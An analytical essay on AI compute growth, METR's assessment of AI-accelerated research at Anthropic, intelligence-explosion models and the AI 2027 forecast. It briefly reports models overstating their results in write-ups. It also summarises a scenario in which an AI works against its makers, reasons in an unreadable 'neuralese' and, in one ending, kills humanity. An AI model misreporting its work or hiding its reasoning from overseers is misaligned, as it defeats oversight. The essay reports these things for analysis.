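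Cheap electricity helps surprisingly little. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports a price of $56 per megawatt-hour in some Chinese regions in 2025. At that price, running Horinger's computing equipment at full power would cost

170 × 8,760 hours × $56 ≈ $83 million a year

This is 1.3% of the estimated cost of building the site. Abundant power is more useful to Huawei because it lets the company use inefficient chips in large numbers, provided it can make them.

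Huawei produces about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia, according to Somala and Bye (2026), who multiply the number of chips by their performance in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* Its main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. According to Epoch AI, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as it could get at home in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. By then, the lower performance of each chip will have become a tighter limit.

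Chip production is growing much faster outside China. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google with AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is almost three times the computing power of all the Ascend 910Cs sold by March.

Horinger is a better guide to Huawei's capabilities than to China's. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, almost nine times Horinger's power. Even so, Epoch AI estimates from customs records that China has received only about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, including chips it made itself, while 72% has gone to the United States.

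### How moving data leaves processors idle

Huawei makes up for weaker chips partly by linking more of them together. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, describe a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips with optical connections. Nvidia's rival system links 72 chips. By Cottier and Bye's conversion rates, the Huawei system has 1.6 times as much computing power, but Tom's Hardware reports that it uses about four times as much electricity.

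These links matter because a processor can't calculate until its data arrives. The speed of a data centre depends on how fast its chips read from their own memory (memory bandwidth) and exchange data with other chips, as well as how fast they do arithmetic, which is all that H100-equivalents measure.

Serving a model to users puts the most strain on memory. To produce one token, a single H100 running a model with 70 billion one-byte weights has to read every weight and perform about two operations with each. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes a second, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* lists its peak speed as 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers.

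Reading: (70 × 10^9) ÷ (3.35 × 10^12) ≈ 21 milliseconds

Arithmetic: (140 × 10^9) ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 0.07 milliseconds

The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time. The usual remedy is to serve many users at once, since the chip can read each weight once and use it for everyone's next token. In this example, about 300 users would keep the arithmetic units fully busy. But the chip also has to store a record of each conversation. If each record takes a gigabyte (an invented figure), the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory have room for the weights and only ten users, and the arithmetic units are busy about 3% of the time. Spreading the model over many chips leaves more memory for conversations, but then the chips have to exchange data for every token.

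Memory bandwidth also limits how fast a single copy can think. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 tokens for an eight-hour working day comes to 8.3 tokens a second. The H100 in the example can produce at most 48 a second for one user, or about six times human speed. Fifty times human speed would be 417 tokens a second, which requires reading 29 terabytes a second from memory. That takes the combined bandwidth of nine H100s or four of Nvidia's newer B200s. A model with a trillion active weights would need 14 times as much. A small team of very fast copies loses less to coordination than a large team of slow ones, but it needs hardware with high memory bandwidth as well as fast computation.

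Training uses memory more efficiently because the model processes many thousands of tokens together, so a chip can use each weight for many tokens every time it reads it. The difficulty is that thousands of chips must keep combining their corrections to the weights. If each training step takes two seconds of arithmetic and half a second of exchanging data, and the chips cannot do both at once, they spend a fifth of their time exchanging data.

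| Number of chips | Arithmetic | Exchanging data | Share of time idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 2 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 20% |
| Twice as many | 1 second | 0.5 seconds | 33% |
| Four times as many | 0.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 50% |

Quadrupling the number of chips makes training only 2.5 times as fast. Engineers recover some of the lost speed by having chips compute while they exchange data, and by giving each chip more work between exchanges. Genewein and colleagues warn that moving data could still come to dominate training time as models grow, without new kinds of hardware or better links between chips.

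The evidence is mixed on whether this problem is getting worse. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, from a venture capital firm, reports that low-precision arithmetic became at least 56 times faster from Nvidia's A100 to its Rubin generation, while memory bandwidth grew only 11-fold. But companies have also improved whole systems. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on an index that includes memory and links, compared with 2.6-fold for arithmetic alone. For this use, data movement has recently improved faster than arithmetic.

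### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, and the record for electrical power every ten. The figure for energy efficiency comes from Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute in the largest language-model training runs | 5-fold |
| Cost of these training runs | 3.5-fold |
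| Computing power of the largest site | 3.3-fold |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5-fold |
| Electrical power of the largest site | 2.3-fold |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold |
| Chip performance per watt | 1.4-fold |

If electrical power grows 2.3-fold a year and efficiency grows 1.4-fold, the largest site's computing capacity would grow 3.2-fold a year, close to the measured rate. Chip sales grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and have grown more slowly since. Epoch AI finds some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

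Training compute can't grow twice as fast as chip sales for long. Developers have managed it by making training runs longer and by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If their share started at a quarter and doubled each year, it would reach 100% in two years. After that, their growth would depend on faster construction worldwide.

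The leading developers can still scale up their training runs with the computing power they have. As of July 2026, the largest training run whose size was known to Epoch AI was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Running at 30% of peak 8-bit speed, Colossus 2 could do that much computation in about nine days and Horinger in four months. Horinger, with 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, could therefore still match a recent record, but Colossus 2 could complete more than a dozen such runs in the same time.

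### Four more years of growth

Genewein and colleagues assume that spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold a year and that chips improve 1.5-fold. Over four years, this gives

2.5^4 ≈ 39 times the spending

1.5^4 ≈ 5 times the performance per dollar

39 × 5 ≈ 200 times the computing power

The first factor is hard to believe. Epoch AI reports that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks came to 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. Investment 39 times as large would be 55% of today's US GDP. Worldwide spending on AI infrastructure would rise from nearly $1 trillion a year to about $39 trillion.

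Recent chip sales suggest slower growth. The computing power sold has grown 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar 1.49-fold, so spending has grown about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, spending would grow eightfold over four years, and computing power would grow 39-fold instead of 200-fold. Investment would still reach about 11% of today's US GDP, or $8 trillion a year worldwide. By comparison, The Information reports an estimate of nearly $7 trillion for all the data centres the world might need to build by 2030, based on McKinsey's projection of demand and a cost of up to $50 billion per gigawatt.

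Large companies have so far paid for much of the construction out of their own earnings. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they have to draw on savings, borrow or find new investors. The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck, in an article introducing a discussion with executives from three AI chip rental companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues instead, based on Anthropic's building plans, that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending has been growing fourfold a year. A company growing that fast can find lenders, but that is little evidence that the whole industry could raise eight times as much in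 2030.

Genewein and colleagues point out that if AI greatly increases economic output, investors will have more money and more reason to spend it on chips. If further progress comes mainly from better algorithms, developers will need much less hardware growth.

Power and chip production also limit the size of training runs. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by the end of the decade, with electrical power as the tightest constraint. Chip production, which depends on high-bandwidth memory and on the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors, would allow about 9 × 10^29 FLOP. Because many training steps have to happen in order, the time data takes to pass through a model and between chips would also limit a run, but only at somewhere between 3 × 10^30 and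 10^32 FLOP.

If the largest training run grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in the spring of 2029 and about 3 × 10^30 by the end of 2030. The later figure exceeds the study's central estimates for both power and chips. On these estimates, the present trend in training compute could last about two and a half more years, but not four.

Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that, if trends continued, the largest single-site AI supercomputer of 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and need 9 gigawatts of power, enough for about nine million American homes. Sevilla and colleagues had found plans for sites of one to five gigawatts. A developer could spread a training run over several sites but would need very fast connections between them.

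Satellite images give some warning of a slowdown, because a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. If the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every seven months from 1.5 million in November 2026, it would reach about 6 million by then. On known plans, the largest site will therefore grow more slowly than it has since 2024, though another company may have a larger site that Epoch AI hasn't found, or may expand one faster than expected.

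### Whether chips are near their physical limits

All these projections assume that chips will keep improving. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for methods that make AI models run with less memory, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that they will not. He reasoned that smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but data still has to travel to the processor, so memory becomes the limit. In his view, graphics chips' performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Later gains came from features that engineers can add only once, such as circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, and from using numbers with fewer bits. A developer can go from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, but there is little room below that. He also expected improvements in how companies connect racks of chips to run out within a few years.

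Price data contradict the claim about 2018, at least for arithmetic. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits it works with, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's score. By this measure, performance per dollar still grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as fast, so its performance per dollar is about 37 times as high.

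The same data partly support Dettmers. Price-performance rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to a single new generation, so the average depends heavily on whether the next generation brings a similar jump. The P100 lacked the special multiplication circuits, so part of the 37-fold gain came from adding them and can't be repeated. Epoch AI also uses the manufacturers' peak speeds, which don't reflect the memory limits central to his argument.

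Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied in *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025) that developers use far less than the full capacity of their hardware. Some leading training runs achieved only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, although engineers had done much better on earlier models. Raising that to 40% would double developers' computing power without more chips. Fu also argued that the best models of the time came from older hardware, so the benefits of newer chips had yet to appear. The gains from using existing chips better are limited, since a developer that reaches 40% can multiply its speed by at most another 2.5.

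*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), by Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, estimates that conventional chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as those of 2023 before they reach a physical limit. The estimate is based on the least energy that such chips could use to switch transistors and send signals along wires. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, chips would reach the limit in about 16 years, around 2039. Engineers may find the last part too expensive, so progress could slow well before then.

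Over the next four years, it would matter less if chips stopped improving than if spending stopped growing. In the extrapolation from Genewein and colleagues' rates, a halt in chip improvement would remove the factor of 5 from better chips and leave the factor of 39 from spending. All further growth would then have to come from buying more chips and electricity, so developers would reach the limits of finance and power sooner.

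### Local opposition

Neighbours and courts can also stop a developer from building. To power Colossus 2 quickly, xAI, now part of SpaceX, installed gas turbines just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, reports that the civil rights organisation NAACP and two environmental law groups sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI was running turbines without permits. State regulators confirmed 46 turbines, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. When the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut them down, xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. That order could have idled tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips.

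Other communities have also objected. TechSpot reports complaints about noise, water use and strain on power grids. This opposition is local, so it is more likely to delay or move projects than to set a national limit. But the capacity of the largest site doubles every seven months, so a project that opens a year late would have to be more than three times as large to rank as high.

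## METR's study of Anthropic: AI that speeds up AI research

If chips, power or money became scarce, progress would depend mainly on better software. Important parts of that software are still missing, including reliable continual learning and feedback on work that no program can check. Many forecasts assume that AI will help invent them, a pathway that Genewein and colleagues call recursive improvement. The evaluation group METR has produced the most detailed outside evidence on whether this has begun.

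### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work at the company by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free.

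The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's best models rose before and after October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could include unreleased models by using the date when most Anthropic employees gained access to them. METR did not try these models itself.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
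|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI scores under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Judgement of most of the METR team, using all the evidence | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |

The 95% interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on which models METR includes and on its assumption about how difficulty is distributed across benchmark tasks. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later change.

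According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The unreleased models also make it hard to argue that Anthropic made one large jump and then returned to its old pace, though someone looking only at public models could do so.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. AI still contributes mostly by helping people. METR found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

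Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said these details could help other developers go faster. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. The benchmark results are fairly good evidence that Anthropic sped up on well-specified tasks, but the public has to trust METR's judgement about why. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it is also unclear how far the result applies to more complex real-world work.

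Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. These figures matter because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

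### Company data on AI-assisted research

The companies' own figures show much larger changes in how researchers work. Patel cites a September post in which Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 a day by the end of August.

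Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. In informal Slack polls in October, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster.

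Such estimates can be badly wrong. When experienced open-source programmers used early-2025 AI tools, they took 19% longer to finish their tasks but believed the tools had made them faster. Models have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but people may be no better now at judging their own speed.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a way around this problem. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight.

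8 ÷ 4.4 ≈ 1.8

The experiment was a pilot with a single task, and it compared two models rather than AI with no AI. It showed that the newer model added a substantial gain to whatever the older one already provided.

### How a tenfold gain in labour could double the pace

A twelvefold gain for researchers may be compatible with a twofold gain for the company. Ajeya Cotra works backwards from METR's result in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

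Her calculation has three steps. The first allows for the fact that better algorithms are only one source of progress, since training compute also grows. If each normally supplies half of the growth in effective compute, and only algorithms speed up, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

0.5 + (3 × 0.5) = 2

Cotra's own range is two to three times, which allows for uncertainty about the overall acceleration and AI's share of it.

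The second step concerns experiments, which need computing power as well as researchers' labour. If the two are equally important and only labour increases, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.

Finally, a company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster, so it needs more and more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra guesses that Anthropic now needs about ten times as much labour as it would have without AI, as if every researcher did ten days' work each day.

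Cotra's estimate is close to the Slack polls' figure of twelve, but this is weak confirmation because her estimate depends on rough assumptions at every step and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI. One researcher told METR that new staff were probably the biggest factor. Another said that AI had led people to try many more ideas, because they used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up.

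Research compute may matter more. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use chips to test ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), Karthik Tadepalli points out that if AI produces more ideas worth testing, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more compute for testing them. He uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

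rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI multiplied labour by four, software progress would speed up about 2.1-fold under this formula. If Anthropic also quadrupled its research compute, software progress would speed up fourfold, and compute would account for 45% of the acceleration, measured in doublings. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportions would leave 44% for AI labour, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that the true share is below half.

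The answer depends on how much research compute Anthropic added and on what counts as AI's contribution. If AI made the extra chips worth buying, some of their effect should count as AI's contribution. But separating the effect of AI from the effect of the chips matters a great deal for a forecast, because a company can copy a model more easily than it can build another data centre.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short LessWrong posts begun in 2024. Frontier progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and almost all of that change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI, may therefore have caused the speedups. Nobody credited coding agents with the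 2024 jump, because agents were not yet good enough.

This fits METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025. It doesn't explain as well why Anthropic's pretraining loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, since reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The next year should provide a better test. After a late switch to new training methods, Anthropic's rate of improvement would hold steady at a faster level, whereas AI that keeps getting better at research should make the rate rise again.

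### Research without human help

Epoch AI tested whether models could do original research by themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of originality.

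A second test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), used tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempts and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

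These results conflict with METR's less than they seem to. At Anthropic, a researcher can choose a promising idea, let Claude write the code and run the experiment, and then decide whether to believe the result. Epoch AI tested the model on doing all of this itself. Anthropic's staff also had stronger internal models. Together, the studies suggest that AI has taken over much of the work of turning an idea into an experiment, while people still do much of the work of deciding which ideas to test and which results to believe.

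The weakness in judgement matters for recursive improvement because a model that chooses its own mediocre idea over a better one will waste experiments, and running more copies of it will waste more. Its errors would also be hard to notice if other copies of the model reviewed the work.

### The mathematics of a software intelligence explosion

If AI eventually takes over all the research, better software will provide more AI researchers on the same hardware, but each further improvement will be harder to find. Progress will accelerate only if the first effect outweighs the second.

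Researchers compare these effects using r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If efficiency doubled 12 times while cumulative effort doubled 10 times, r would be 1.2. In the simplest version of the model:

1. Doubling efficiency requires multiplying cumulative effort by 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.
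3. After each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so they supply effort twice as fast.
4. Dividing the second factor by the third gives the change in time:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and researchers call the result a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, progress continues but slows down.

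If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it doubles about every 7.6 months. Full automation that made research eight times as fast would cut this to about one month, which the table uses as the length of the first doubling.

| r | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 53 months |
| 1 | The same time | 10 months |
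| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6.3 months |

Even with r at 0.7, the first few doublings would come much faster than they do now, so automation could speed up progress for a while without causing an intelligence explosion.

Estimates of r vary widely because researchers infer it from rough historical data on software efficiency and the number of people working to improve it. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, centred on about 1.2, which favours an explosion, though much of the range does not.

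The simple formula includes no upper limit on the gain. With r fixed at 1.2, a millionfold gain would take about eight months, and all further doublings combined would take less than one more month. Real software has limits, so r has to fall as developers approach them. Davidson and Houlden put the total possible gain at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million to ten quadrillion. They gave about a 60% chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into one year, and only about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten years of progress.

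### Experiments and the shortage of compute

The simple version assumes that labour alone drives research. Greenblatt's formula gives a different answer if research compute stays fixed. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises the rate of progress by only 2^0.55, or 1.46-fold. With r at 1.2, the time for each doubling changes by a factor of

2^(1/1.2 − 0.55) ≈ 1.22

Progress would slow down instead of exploding. On these assumptions, an explosion would require r to be above about 1.8.

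But better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If every doubling of efficiency halved the compute an experiment needed, the number of experiments would double along with the number of researchers, and r above 1 would again be enough. This argument works well for experiments on small models, but it may fail for algorithms whose benefits appear only at large scale, because each new generation needs larger tests. Josephson thinks such algorithms account for most past gains.

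In formulas like Greenblatt's, enough labour can also make up for any shortage of compute, which may be too optimistic. Each idea may instead need a certain amount of testing that extra thinking cannot replace. If so, research would stop speeding up once every chip was in constant use on the best available experiments.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) applies METR's findings to this dispute by dividing the feedback loop into three links. First, more capable models must supply more research labour. This link looks much stronger than he had thought, because about two years' worth of benchmark progress produced a very large increase in labour. Second, more labour must produce more research progress despite limited compute. Third, research effort must lead to better models, which looks slightly easier than before.

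The second link remains the most doubtful. On an extreme bottleneck view, extra labour barely helps unless compute growth also accelerates. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against that view. This evidence is weaker if Anthropic rapidly increased its research compute. The result doesn't test the more plausible idea that compute will limit research to several times today's pace. Davidson first wrote in his post that the result ruled out strong bottleneck views, but he softened that claim within a week.

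METR reported no clear bottlenecks for the next twelve months. This moderately supports the expectation of further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion is more likely than he had thought but far from inevitable.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes the feedback loop through a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. The company focuses on building AI that can do AI research, and each model helps develop the next.

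| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Do the work of the best programmers, faster and more cheaply | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Outperform the best human AI researchers | September 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Outperform them by a very wide margin | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Far exceed the best people at every cognitive task | December 2027 |

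The scenario includes several of the missing software parts. In January 2027, OpenBrain's second model, Agent-2, begins to learn continually because the company keeps retraining it on new data. One of two larger advances in March is "neuralese", in which the model feeds its internal lists of numbers back into itself instead of writing its thoughts in words. This gives the model a richer memory, because a written token carries only a small part of the information inside the network, but people can no longer read its reasoning.

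The other is iterated distillation and amplification. OpenBrain lets copies of a model think for a long time, collaborate and check one another's work, which produces better answers than one copy could give quickly. It then trains a new model to give such answers directly, and repeats the process. AlphaZero improved in a similar way by training its network on the results of search. The method needs a way to tell which of the copies' answers are better, which is difficult in domains without reliable checks.

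The resulting model, Agent-3, is the superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. Algorithmic progress becomes only about four times as fast, because coding is one part of research and experiments still need compute. Agent-4, the superhuman researcher, raises this to about fifty times, or roughly a year's progress each week. The scenario assumes that better judgement about which experiments to run will largely overcome compute bottlenecks.

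The accompanying *Compute Forecast* assumes that the world will have AI chips equivalent to about 100 million H100s by the end of 2027, and that the leading company will control 15% to 20% of them. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so its stock would have to grow 3 to 3.4-fold each year to reach 15 to 20 million by then. That is slower than its growth over the previous two years but faster than the recent growth in worldwide chip sales, so OpenAI would need a larger share of the supply.

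By October 2027 in the story, OpenBrain has evidence that Agent-4 is working against its makers. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps using Agent-4 because a Chinese rival is close behind, and its AI systems eventually kill humanity. In the other, it shuts Agent-4 down, returns to models whose reasoning people can read, and builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee.

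### How the forecast changed

The scenario's dates have since moved later and then earlier again. Its term for an AI that could replace all of a company's programmers is now "automated coder".

| Date of forecast | What the forecasters expected |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Automated coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
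| August 2026 | Slightly earlier; a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably during 2027 (all the forecasters) |

In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made their model rely less on METR's time horizons, because nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding. They prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. They measure the gain over normal speed, so a rise from 1.5 to 2 times normal speed counts as one doubling, because the gain goes from 0.5 to 1.

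The November revision came five days after METR's assessment, which was the biggest single influence on it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI alone now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast. This is about what one gets by crediting AI with 80% of one doubling:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

It puts actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

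They then used several methods to forecast when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent rate of improvement in research judgement gave July to September 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic's data on the share of research work at each level of automation gave late 2027, and extrapolating employees' reports of their own speed gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched a 1.7-fold acceleration, the median was February 2027. Also requiring the runs to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May made the median later.

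Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. All these forecasts assume that companies don't deliberately slow down. Most of the methods also assume that the fast progress of the past year or so will continue, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. A forecast that moves by more than a year in three months will probably move again, in either direction, after the next surprising result.

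### Whether superintelligence could follow by 2030

Patel wrote in November that until a few months earlier he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Automated research would then fit so much progress into a year that AI would match or exceed the best experts in every field by 2030.

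He mainly argues that AI research rewards persistence and the ability to connect known ideas, which are the strengths AI has shown in mathematics. His example is the transformer. Many researchers had used attention before the transformer paper appeared in 2017, and Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the design two years earlier. Millions of AIs working tirelessly might find many combinations of known ideas that people have overlooked.

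Epoch AI's October test counts against this argument. The models had a clear measure of success and a large budget, but found only a small part of what people had found. Patel could reply that these were public models working for a short time, and that AI went from minor results to a Millennium problem within a year.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open language models, argues in *Lossy Self-Improvement* (2026) that much is lost at each step of the feedback loop. AI automates narrow, clearly scored tasks more easily than research as a whole, extra agents bring diminishing returns, and people still have to decide how to divide scarce compute between competing projects. His view fits the gap between the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report and the twofold gain in its models.

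The best reply is that METR's measure of the pace of progress already included these losses, and the pace had still roughly doubled. A lossy process can also accelerate if the gain from each generation exceeds the losses. But METR's result covers only one year, in which people remained in charge of the research. It can't show whether the losses will shrink as AI takes over more of the work or grow as the easy parts run out.

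Naam's doubts about large teams of agents apply here too. If extra agents mostly add speed, a million copies of an AI researcher could quickly run out of the ideas that one copy was capable of finding. But if they found even a modest improvement, the next model could solve problems that none of them could, and the company would copy that model instead.

This reply holds only if the copies can find the improvement. They are most likely to find it where experiments give quick, reliable results, such as in testing whether a new method lowers prediction error. A method for learning over several years, or for judging which scientific questions are worth asking, might take years to test no matter how many researchers were available.
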